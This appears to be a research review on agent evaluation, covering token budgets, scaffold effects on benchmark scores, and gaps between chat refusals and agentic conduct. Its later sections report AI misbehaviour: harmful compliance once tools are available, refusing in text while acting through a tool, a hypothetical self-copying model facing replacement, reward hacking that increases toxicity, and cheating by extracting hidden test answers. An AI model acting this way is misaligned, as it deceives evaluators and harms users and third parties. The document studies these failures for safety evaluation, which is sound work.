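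In hacking, by contrast, all ten models tested on AISI's 71 shorter tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. For about 8 percent of those tasks, agents succeeded only after using at least 10 million tokens. In a longer exercise called The Last Ones, an agent must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

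AISI also expressed the results for the shorter hacking tasks as a *time horizon*. A model's 80 percent time horizon is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best models, a twentyfold increase in the token budget, from 2.5 million to 50 million, raised the estimated horizon about sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

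A developer might well treat a system that can reliably do two hours of an expert hacker's work differently from one that can do fourteen hours, so the difference is large enough for step 3. The token budget also affects forecasts. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens, because newer models made better use of the extra budget.

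However, coupling does not explain all of the gain from larger token budgets, because an agent can also use the extra tokens to think for longer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents had no tools and still gained about 8 points, even when they weren't told whether their answers were right. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of judgements about scientific ideas, limited the number of messages rather than tokens. Most models became more accurate as the limit rose from 15 to 30 to 50, though some levelled off earlier. The agents used their messages to gather and verify evidence from a fixed collection of documents, so a longer search can help even when no new information is available outside that collection.

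Some of what looks like persistence can also be luck. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten separate runs that shared the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them found the answer. With ten runs, the success rate rose from 50 to 78 percent on HealthBench, after they converted its graded scores to pass or fail, and from 42 to 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam. It rose by only 3 to 6 points on the mathematics and software benchmarks, where agents had to build on earlier work. An evaluator can therefore find much of the extra performance on stand-alone questions by asking the model the same question several times with no environment, although somebody still has to pick out the correct answer.

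### Feedback and checking

The same study varied feedback. In one condition, the scaffold reported after each submission whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, what it scored. In the other, the scaffold confirmed only that the answer had been saved. In both, the agent could keep trying until it used up its budget or began to repeat itself.

On Humanity's Last Exam, attempts after the first added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. The other three benchmarks also showed somewhat larger gains with feedback, but the effect on final success was not statistically significant. On TerminalBench, agents with feedback made 90 percent of their total gain within 5 submissions, while agents without it needed up to 14. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that feedback helped agents decide sooner when to stop, revise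 their answer or switch approach. But among runs that eventually succeeded, feedback did not reliably reduce the number of submissions before the first correct answer.

These results help explain AISI's broader finding that extra compute is most useful where agents can check their own work. A programmer's agent can run the tests, and a hacker's agent can see whether an exploit worked, so each can detect its mistakes and use its remaining budget to correct them. A model that answers a medical question gets no such feedback. It may revise its answer many times without learning whether the new version is better, and it may abandon a good one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission in runs without feedback, success fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. It fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a correct answer and then made it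 worse.

Checking is a plausible but unproven explanation, because the study did not compare agents that could check their answers with otherwise identical agents that could not. Some results also fit it imperfectly. Agents benefited from a larger budget on Humanity's Last Exam even though they could not verify their answers, and being told their scores on HealthBench gave them no significant advantage. AISI lists where and why extra compute helps among its open questions.

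A simple calculation shows how much checking could matter in a long task. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the agent gets each step wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the whole task. If checking repairs a share $r$ of the mistakes, the chance of success is

$$P = \left[1-\varepsilon(1-r)\right]^n.$$

An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right and never checks its work has a chance of $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent, of completing 100 steps. If checking repairs nine mistakes in ten, only one step in a thousand stays wrong, and the chance rises to $0.999^{100}$, or about 90 percent. At 80 percent reliability, the agent without checks can complete about 22 steps and the agent with checks about 223. Both agents use a model with the same accuracy per step, so an evaluator who measured only that accuracy could not tell them apart.

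The formula assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of mistakes at others, that every mistake is equally likely to be repaired, and that checking never introduces new ones. Real agents violate these assumptions, so they may succeed more or less often than the formula predicts. If one run in every hundred went wrong at every step and the rest had no mistakes, average accuracy per step would still be 99 percent, but 99 percent of runs would succeed even without checks. Conversely, an agent that misunderstands its task may write a test with the same misunderstanding, which will catch slips but miss the errors that matter most.

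An agent also has to use the feedback it can get. The agent that was fixing the failing software test never reran it after its last edit, so the repair rate $r$ for that mistake was zero even though a nearly perfect check was available. The repair rate therefore depends on the model's habits as well as on the tools. An evaluator could estimate part of it without a live run by planting mistakes in recorded histories and measuring how often the model notices and corrects them. However, planted mistakes may be easier to spot than the model's own.

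## How much the choice of scaffold changes measured capability

Evaluators usually swap one complete scaffold for another rather than change one feature at a time. With the same model and tasks, some studies of these swaps report gaps of more than 25 percentage points, while others report almost none. Every result below comes from a coupled evaluation, so the comparisons show how far a finding about one system applies to another that contains the same model.

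### Types of scaffold

The simplest common scaffold is little more than the basic agent loop. In ReAct, the standard version, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In a *planner-then-executor* scaffold, the model first writes a plan without tools, then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out with tools.

Other scaffolds divide the work among several roles. In Triframe, a scaffold used by the research organisation METR, an adviser suggests a strategy before every action, several actors propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. The scaffold executes only the highest-rated proposal.

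OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are commercial scaffolds for programming. Codex is a simple loop with a sophisticated file editor. Claude Code is also a loop, but its main agent can start subagents to search the files or plan the next steps. Both give the model much longer instructions than ReAct does. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which classifies coding agents by their source code, identifies twelve dimensions on which scaffolds differ. Two complete scaffolds usually differ on several of them, so if swapping one for the other changes a model's score, the swap alone doesn't reveal which differences were responsible.

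### A test with predictions made in advance

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The questions require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The scaffolds were ReAct, a planner-then-executor, and one with separate planner, actor and rater roles. Five models attempted every question three times with private reasoning switched off. Starace had published four predictions beforehand.

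One of Starace's four predictions held, that at least one model would show a gap of 10 points or more between its best and worst scaffold on the easier Level 1 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a gap of 23. Starace also expected the three-role scaffold to beat ReAct on the harder Level 2 questions but not on Level 1. On Level 2 it clearly did so only for Anthropic's models, and not for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Starace expected the planner-then-executor scaffold to have an advantage on questions with attached documents. It had one in only one of ten combinations of model and level, and that advantage disappeared once Starace removed attempts affected by a software fault. Only 16 questions had attached documents, so this was a weak test. The prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold also failed.

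The largest gap in the study was for Claude Opus 4.7 on Level 2, where it scored 84 percent with the three-role scaffold and 56 percent with ReAct. This 28-point gap excludes attempts in which Anthropic's web-fetching tool returned an error code that Anthropic's library could not read. The primary analysis counts those attempts as wrong, which reduces the gap to 14 points. Counting them as wrong lowers the two structured scaffolds' scores because of a fault in Anthropic's software. But excluding them may inflate those scores, because the fault arose after the software had trimmed web addresses from a long history, and long histories are probably more common with hard questions.

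The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser but no text editor, while the other two had a search tool and an editor, so the gap for Opus combines the effects of the loop and the tools. The planner-then-executor and the three-role scaffold had identical tools, and on Level 2, with the faulty attempts excluded, their scores differed by 1 point for Opus and 26 for Haiku. The arrangement of roles can therefore matter a lot, but the clearest evidence for that comes from Haiku, the weakest of the three Anthropic models.

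### Comparisons that found small gaps

METR measures the length of tasks that agents can complete, and some readers suspected that its plain scaffolds were lowering models' scores. In February 2026 METR reported how Claude Opus 4.5 performed in Claude Code and in ReAct, and how GPT-5 performed in Codex and in Triframe. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent. The first result is nearly a tie. The second favors Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

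Such percentages measure how consistently the data favour one scaffold, not how large the difference is, so METR's result does not rule out a moderate gap. METR tested whether Claude Code had run short of tokens by raising its budget from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed the estimate. The commercial scaffolds may have been at a disadvantage because they normally work alongside a human. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

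Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. Tokens per solved task differed far more, by a factor of about 40 for both models. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, they ranged from about 28,000 in Goose to 1.1 million in OpenCode.

Some of that ratio may come from differences in how the programs count tokens, which Vats and Golev list among the likely causes. Goose's total averages roughly 750 tokens per turn, which is very low for an agent that has to send its instructions and history to the model each time. OpenCode's instructions and tool definitions alone take up about 7,000 tokens per step.

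The scaffolds also failed in different ways. Goose's agents failed mostly because they gave up, while OpenHands-SDK's more often submitted a wrong solution. With one of the two models, OpenCode's agents ran out of time more often than OpenHands-SDK's. Someone supervising these agents would need to watch for different problems even where the pass rates were equal.

Vats and Golev ran each combination once, so they could not separate a scaffold's effect from chance variation. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reran unchanged agents to measure this variation. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a shell and never trims its history. On 45 hard software repairs, rerunning the same agent typically changed the outcome of 13 percent of the tasks, from pass to fail or the reverse. Swapping the scaffold also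 changed 13 percent, while swapping the model changed 26 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36, 37 and 36 tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode.

On a larger set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han compared three scaffolds in pairs for each of four models. In eight of the twelve comparisons, they could rule out a gap of more than 5 points. The clearest exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. When a reply reaches its maximum length, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. Thirty-four of OpenCode's attempts ended at that limit, and all but one of them failed.

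With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks, but averaged over the seven models, no scaffold had a detectable advantage on these tasks. The cost differences also depended on the model. The most expensive scaffold cost less than 10 percent more than the cheapest for Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much for GLM-5.3-Flash, without a detectable gain in passes.

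### The CORE-Bench episode

A much larger gap emerged in December 2025. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes HAL, a project that tests models on nine benchmarks with standard scaffolds. In one benchmark, CORE-Bench, an agent must reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. HAL's scaffold for this benchmark, CORE-Agent, contains prompts written for this kind of work.

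Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench with the CORE-Agent scaffold. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the HAL team that the model did far better in Claude Code, and the team confirmed a score of 78 percent, as it explained in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Changing the scaffold thus raised the score by 36 points. The score later rose another 17 points, to 95 percent, because the team corrected the grading of eight tasks and removed one that had become impossible.

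The same swap affected other models differently. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 33 to 47 percent and Sonnet 4.5 from 44 to 62. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51 percent with CORE-Agent and almost 10 points lower with Claude Code. The older Opus model therefore looked better than the newer one with CORE-Agent but far worse with Claude Code. CORE-Bench has only 45 tasks, so the drop for Opus 4.1 amounts to about four tasks and could be due to chance. A 36-point gain amounts to 16 tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

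The HAL team suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one. METR's finding that Claude Code had no advantage over ReAct with the same model fits the second explanation better. It suggests that CORE-Agent was an unusually poor match for Opus 4.5 rather than that Claude Code was an unusually good one. But the tasks differed, so this is not conclusive.

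Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Just a Wrapper?*, analysed HAL's public data for 18 models. They mostly compared a general-purpose scaffold with scaffolds made for particular benchmarks. In the strongest cases, a specialised scaffold achieved the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. When they predicted accuracy from price and benchmark, adding the scaffold's name improved the prediction more than adding the model's name.

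This does not establish that scaffolds generally matter more than models. Most of the scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, so it is hard to tell a good scaffold from an easy benchmark, though Gundlach and colleagues tried to correct for this. Their baseline was also a single, unusual scaffold in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. They point out that the other scaffolds would have looked far better still against a baseline without tools.

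### Why the average can be zero when every score changes

A scaffold that helps some models and harms others may have no effect on average. Suppose that two models have these scores:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Model B | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Switching from scaffold 1 to scaffold 2 lowers model A's score by 20 points and raises model B's by 20. The two models have the same average score, and so do the two scaffolds. Someone who tested only with scaffold 1 would conclude that A is better, while someone who tested only with scaffold 2 would conclude that B is better.

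Statisticians describe such a grid by splitting each score into four parts,

$$B_{mh} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how far model $m$'s average lies from it, and $\beta_h$ is how far scaffold $h$'s average does. The rest, $\gamma_{mh}$, is the *interaction effect*, which depends on the particular combination. When every model runs in every scaffold, the variance of the scores splits in the same way:

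$$\mathrm{Var}(B) = \mathrm{Var}(\alpha) + \mathrm{Var}(\beta) + \mathrm{Var}(\gamma).$$

In the example, every $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is zero and every $\gamma$ is 10 or −10, so the entire variance of 100 comes from the interaction. If model B had scored 60 and 40 like model A, the variance would still be 100 and each model's score would still change by 20 points between scaffolds, but all of the variance would come from the scaffold. A scaffold effect that is equal for all models makes scores from different scaffolds incomparable, but it doesn't change how the models rank within each scaffold.

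The two Opus models were each tested on CORE-Bench in two scaffolds. If Opus 4.1 scored 42 percent in Claude Code, the interaction between model and scaffold accounts for about 58 percent of the variance among the four scores, and the model and the scaffold account for about 21 percent each.

The choice of scaffold can also affect scores more than the choice of model. Zhang and colleagues, who want developers to disclose their scaffolds, tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 software repair tasks and averaged two runs of each combination. Switching scaffolds changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within a scaffold changed the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The scaffold accounts for about 88 percent of the variance in their nine published averages, the model for 3 percent and the interaction between the two for 9 percent.

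Zhang and colleagues' experimental design favoured a large scaffold effect, because they chose models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard and scaffolds that ranged from a bare loop with no retries to one that checked its work and could restore earlier states. Liu and Han compared three mature products that all do the basic job well. Both results can be correct, because the share of variance due to scaffolds depends on how much the tested scaffolds differ.

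Zhang and colleagues also cite six rank reversals in nine comparisons as evidence of interaction, but they ran each combination only twice. If a rerun changes 13 percent of outcomes, as in Liu and Han's hard tasks, chance alone would probably produce about four-fifths of the interaction in Zhang's grid. For this reason *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison on medical tasks, treats variation between repeated runs as a separate component. It also shows that two common summaries, the variance across scaffolds for a fixed model and the variance across models for a fixed scaffold, both include the interaction. In the two-by-two example, both equal 100 even though neither the models nor the scaffolds differ on average.

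### What a leaderboard can rank

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied this reasoning to nearly 30,000 agent runs from HAL. They asked how reliably each benchmark ranks models, where 1 means that all of the variation in average scores reflects lasting differences between the models. With $n_T$ tasks and $n_S$ scaffolds, the reliability is

$$R = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_T} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{n_S} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_T n_S}}.$$

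Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{MT}^2$ and $\sigma_{MS}^2$ reflect how much a model's advantage depends on the task and on the scaffold, respectively, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining noise. The average effect of a scaffold does not appear because raising every model's score equally leaves the ranking unchanged. Adding tasks shrinks the terms that contain $n_T$, but only adding scaffolds shrinks $\sigma_{MS}^2/n_S$.

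Across the nine benchmarks, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, while the reliability of rankings of fixed model and scaffold combinations was never below 0.93. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10. On Online Mind2Web, a web navigation benchmark, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. A customer can therefore use these leaderboards to see which complete system did best, but several of them provide little evidence about which model is best.

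The estimates rest on only two or three scaffolds per benchmark, and different methods can give conflicting impressions. Hardy and colleagues found that model rankings were more stable across scaffolds on CORE-Bench than on any other benchmark, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the CORE-Bench ranking tended to reverse between CORE-Agent and Claude Code. The choice of models may explain the conflict, since Hardy and colleagues had 34 models across three scaffolds, while the comparison with Claude Code involved only Anthropic's models.

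### Does the gap shrink as models improve?

There is good reason to expect scaffolds to matter less as models improve, and *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) predicts this for complex scaffolds. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), scaffolds written by stronger models raised the average score of GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, by 27.5 points. The gains were smaller when the model using the scaffold was stronger, since it made fewer errors that a scaffold could correct and had more correct behaviour that a scaffold could disrupt.

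A model can also learn to do what a scaffold did for it. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes experiments that trained models to match a scaffolded teacher's performance without the scaffold. Students the same size as the teacher still performed worse, but larger students narrowed the gap and sometimes closed it. This supports the expectation for scaffolds that supply a procedure, such as planning before acting. The expectation does not apply to scaffolds that control what information reaches the model, because even a more skilled model cannot recover information that the scaffold has discarded. GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model than most discussed here, still gained 45 points on ARC-AGI-3 at high effort when its scaffold kept its reasoning.

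Measurements conflict on whether weaker or stronger models are more sensitive to the scaffold. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, Harness-Bench, in which weaker models were more sensitive. In Starace's data with the faulty attempts excluded, the gaps on Level 1 fell with capability, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but on Level 2 they were 26, 22 and 28. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual office work, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score and was more sensitive than GLM-5.1. Opus scored 92.3 percent in Claude Code and 69.8 percent in Codex, while GLM-5.1 scored between 78 and 79 percent in all four scaffolds.

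Part of the disagreement may come from measuring gaps in percentage points. Suppose a better scaffold multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. A model that succeeds 50 percent of the time would rise to 60 percent, but one that succeeds 90 percent of the time would rise only to about 93. The same improvement looks a third as large because the stronger model has less room to improve. This could explain why Starace's gaps shrank with capability on easy questions but not on hard ones, where even Opus had room to improve. Starace mentions both this possibility and the possibility that a poor scaffold leaves more of a capable model's ability unused on hard tasks, but the data don't show which explanation is right.

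Zhang and colleagues argue that better models will not remove the gap, noting that scaffolds have grown more complex as models have improved. But developers may have added complexity to attempt harder tasks, which they would do even if the benefit on any given task were shrinking. Liu and Han found small differences between scaffolds for Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than any of Starace's. Their results count against the view that strong models always depend heavily on their scaffolds, but cover only software repair in three capable scaffolds.

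### Models trained for one scaffold

Fine-tuned language models offer direct evidence that a model can come to rely on the scaffold it was trained in. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, 2026) examined open models fine-tuned on recordings of agents working in one scaffold, OpenHands. These models did well in OpenHands but much worse in other scaffolds, a gap the same models did not show before fine-tuning. Liu and Han put the largest loss at 29 points.

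The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes three behaviors a model can learn when trained in a single scaffold. It may produce actions only in the format that scaffold accepts, rely on information appearing in a particular order, or depend on the scaffold to signal when to reflect and stop.

Developers can counter these habits by varying the scaffold during training. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) tested this with a Qwen model. Before the extra training, the model scored 32.5 percent in the scaffold ZeroClaw, 11.4 in OpenClaw and 12.2 in Codex. Training in ZeroClaw alone raised the OpenClaw score by 3.3 points and the Codex score by 4.6. Training in all three raised those scores by 9.5 and 20.3 points, and also gave the best result in ZeroClaw. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) went further and built many small scaffolds for training, so that the model would cope with ones it had never seen.

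A company that sells both a model and a scaffold has less reason to do this. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could train its models inside Claude Code while adapting Claude Code to them, giving the pair an advantage that outside developers could not easily copy. They say they cannot tell from their data whether this has happened. *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which companies' models performed best in their own scaffolds, and the PolyWorkBench scores for Claude Opus 4.8 fit that pattern. METR's ties do not fit it, nor does Liu and Han's result for Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard repairs, where Claude Code had no lead.

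## Risks that appear when the model can act

The scaffold comparisons mostly measured what agents can accomplish. Step 3 of the argument also covers risk, which depends on a system's propensities as well as its capabilities. Evaluators often measure propensities by asking the model questions, so it matters whether its answers match what it does when it can act.

### From answers to conduct

In a typical safety questionnaire, the evaluator describes a situation in a few sentences and asks the model what it would do, often with a short list of options. Inferring an agent's conduct from the answers relies on *scaffold-generalization*, the assumption that the answers carry over to the model in its scaffold. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also identify *situation-generalization*, the assumption that behaviour in some situations carries over to the others the system will meet. They concentrate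 on scaffold-generalization because most tests, including those that couple the model to its tools, need situation-generalization.

They illustrate it with a model that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that a new version will take its place tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. An agent working at the same company would instead receive messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a list of files, and a cheerful email announcing the upgrade. Nothing in this material points out that the agent could copy itself, and nobody asks whether it would.

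The inputs therefore differ, since a questionnaire highlights the morally relevant facts and an agent has to pick them out. Outputs also differ. The model in the questionnaire chooses between two or three ready-made actions, while an agent builds long sequences out of simple commands, each of which may look harmless. Through continued interaction, an agent also sees the results of its actions and adapts to them, so a harmful pattern may emerge only after many steps. Internal processing differs when the scaffold gives the model a memory or prompts it to plan. In the equations for the agent loop, differences in inputs and internal processing come from the contexts that the scaffold $H$ builds, differences in outputs come from the available actions $a_t$, and continued interaction depends on the environment's rule $T$.

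These differences can also make an agent safer than its answers suggest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite work in which training models to reason about written safety rules before replying made them more resistant to harmful requests. A scaffold that prompts for more reasoning might have a similar effect.

Scaffold-generalization could be true despite these four differences. Someone who fills in a personality questionnaire also reads a one-line description, ticks a box and gets no reaction from anybody, but the result can still be informative if people who describe themselves as outgoing behave that way at parties. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young use this comparison to explain what a valid questionnaire would need, and they accept that scaffold-generalization is an open empirical question. They also argue that there would be little reason to develop scaffolds if a model's answers already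 revealed the scaffolds' effects. This argument is weaker, because an agent can be useful even if it does exactly what the model would have said it would do. A travel company may want such an agent because its customers need the booking made. The case against scaffold-generalization therefore depends on studies that compare what the same model says and does.

### Refusing in chat and complying as an agent

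*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 explicitly harmful tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment. Each task requires two to eight tools, usually in a particular order. The tools are simulated, so the agent's emails are never delivered, and the scaffold is a simple loop. The agent earns points on a checklist for the parts of the task it completes, so an incompetent agent gets a low score even if it never refuses.

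When the researchers simply gave the models the tasks, GPT-4o refused 48.9 percent and Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1 percent. On the tasks it did not refuse, GPT-4o scored about 90 percent, the same as on harmless versions of the tasks. Its safety training stopped it from starting about half of the tasks but did not make it worse at the rest.

To compare agent tasks with chat, Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote similar requests that needed only a written answer. GPT-4o refused 72.7 percent of these in chat and 50.0 percent of the corresponding tasks as an agent. Three Claude models also refused less often as agents, each by about 7 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, went from 95.5 to 88.6 percent. These rates are all consistent with a sample of 44 requests, in which case a 7-point gap would be three requests. The four models ranked in the same order on both tests, but the chat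 test overestimated how often each would refuse as an agent.

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger gap in web browsing. The study matched 100 harmful browser tasks with chat requests. For example, the chat version of one task is to write an email that would persuade somebody to reveal their social security number, and the browser version is to write to a named recipient for the same purpose. GPT-4o attempted 12 percent of the harmful behaviours in chat and 74 percent as a browser agent, whether or not the attempts would have succeeded.

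In 53 of the browser tasks, the harm lies in what the agent does on a website, and each click may be harmless by itself. For instance, helping somebody log in is legal, but trying one password after another on a stranger's account is not. A test that scored each action separately could pass every action.

Both studies changed more than the model's ability to act. Kumar and colleagues added details such as a recipient's address so that the agent could finish without further help. Andriushchenko and colleagues told their agents to call all the necessary tools and not to ask follow-up questions, which may have encouraged compliance. Adding an instruction to refuse malicious requests raised GPT-4o's refusal rate from 48.9 to 82.6 percent, while instead telling it to reason about its plan before acting raised the rate to 61.7 percent. A few sentences in the scaffold can therefore change the refusal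 rate as much as moving from chat to tools did.

Chiang et al.'s *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable than Standalone LLMs?* (2025) points to three features of web agents that may contribute to the gap. The scaffold puts the user's request into the system prompt (the standing instructions that developers normally write), the model generates actions over several steps, and it processes a growing record of observations and past actions. The paper also warns that tests on imitation websites can be misleading. Kumar and colleagues used such websites for 77 of their 100 tasks to avoid harming real people.

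### A gap that appears at the first tool call

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested tool access with almost none of the other features that usually distinguish an agent from a chatbot. Their scaffold had no memory or planning step. It only described five tools to the model, which could then reply in words or propose a tool call. The researchers wrote matched versions of each request, with and without tools, for settings in finance, healthcare, education and law. A call counted as unsafe if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, for instance by requesting protected patient data or leaving out a required approval.

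If $R$ is the set of harmful requests that a model refused in chat, their main measure is

$$D = \frac{\text{number of requests in } R \text{ that led to an unsafe call when tools were available}}{\text{number of requests in } R}.$$

Dividing only by the number of refused requests prevents a model from getting a high value just because it rarely refuses. The results below are for five open-weight models, each tested on 384 harmful requests.

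| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call after refusing in chat ($D$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |

Here the chat test did not even rank the models correctly. Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen made unsafe calls nearly twice as often as Llama. Across the five models, the rank correlation between refusing in chat and avoiding unsafe calls is about −0.1, or almost no relationship.

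Command R looks safest in the last two columns, but it rarely used tools. It made a call in response to 11 percent of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also used a tool for only 40 percent of the harmless requests, compared with 83 percent for Llama. Its low rate of unsafe calls may therefore reflect a reluctance to use tools more than good judgement, and a later version that used tools more readily could be more dangerous.

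The requests with tools were worded differently from the chat requests and named specific tools. Models often answer a reworded question differently, so the wording may explain some of the gap. Comparing two wordings of the same request in chat would measure this effect. Safety reminders in the system prompt reduced $D$ from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma and from 37 to 11 percent for Llama, but Qwen still made unsafe calls after 39 percent of its refusals.

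Because the scaffold was so simple, this gap does not depend on feedback from an environment. An evaluator could find it by putting tool descriptions into a fixed prompt and inspecting the calls the model proposes, without running them. Step 4 of the argument may therefore fail for this risk, although an ordinary chat test would have missed the gap.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They averaged each model's internal activity on harmful chat requests and subtracted the average on harmless ones to get a pattern associated with refusal. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker pattern predicted unsafe calls. When an unsafe case and a safe case were paired at random, the pattern was weaker in the unsafe one 76 to 86 percent of the time, depending on the model. Restoring the pattern to its strength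 in chat prevented 13 to 90 percent of the unsafe calls, mostly because the model then made no call at all. The weaker pattern therefore explains part of the gap, which supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's point about internal processing.

A model can also refuse a request in its text but carry out the forbidden action with a tool call in the same run. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found 219 such cases across six models, even though the system prompt stressed safety. Some of these may have been exploratory calls made before the model decided to refuse. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an agent built on GPT-5.1 that posted a spam review, then declined in its final message to help with spam. An evaluator who read only that message would have counted the run as safe.

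### Training that fixes the answers

Safety training may help explain why models refuse more often in chat. Standard methods show a model a short prompt, compare possible written replies and reinforce the better one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that developers who train a model this way and then deploy it as an agent rely on an assumption closely related to scaffold-generalization, namely that a model that has learned to reply well will also act well in whatever scaffold a customer puts it in.

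Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence against this assumption. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a misaligned model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that rewards the replies human raters prefer. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks. A developer who tested the model only in chat would have concluded that the training had worked.

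The chat evaluations presumably also resembled the training more closely than the agentic tasks did. The failure may therefore be part of a more general problem, where training corrects behaviour in familiar situations but leaves it unchanged in unfamiliar ones. If so, some written tests that differed enough from the training might also have exposed the problem.

Training on text can also affect tool use. A small pilot in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the models then called a tool less often for harmful requests and kept the harmless behaviour that the pilot tested. But Llama-3.2-3B also called the tool less often for harmless requests, doing so only 80.7 percent of the time. The pilot shows that refusals can carry over from text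 to tools, but it can't show how reliably they do, because it used a single training run for each combination.

### Risks that need a responsive environment

An agent's first action often shows whether it will refuse a harmful request, but other risks develop as the environment responds. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes early examples. An agent told to increase engagement on Twitter can read its earlier posts and make the next ones more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. The user may have asked only for engagement, and the model's weights never change, but feedback during the run leads the agent to pursue that goal in ways that increasingly harm other people. Pan and colleagues argued that tests on fixed datasets miss such effects.

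Small changes can compound over repeated revisions. If each revision makes a post 10 percent more toxic, the post will be about 2.6 times as toxic as the original after ten revisions, though someone who compared each version only with the one before might notice little difference.

More capable agents can also exploit flaws in the test itself. In June 2026, METR reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating on software tasks by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

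METR's estimate of the model's time horizon at a 50 percent success rate depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none reported |

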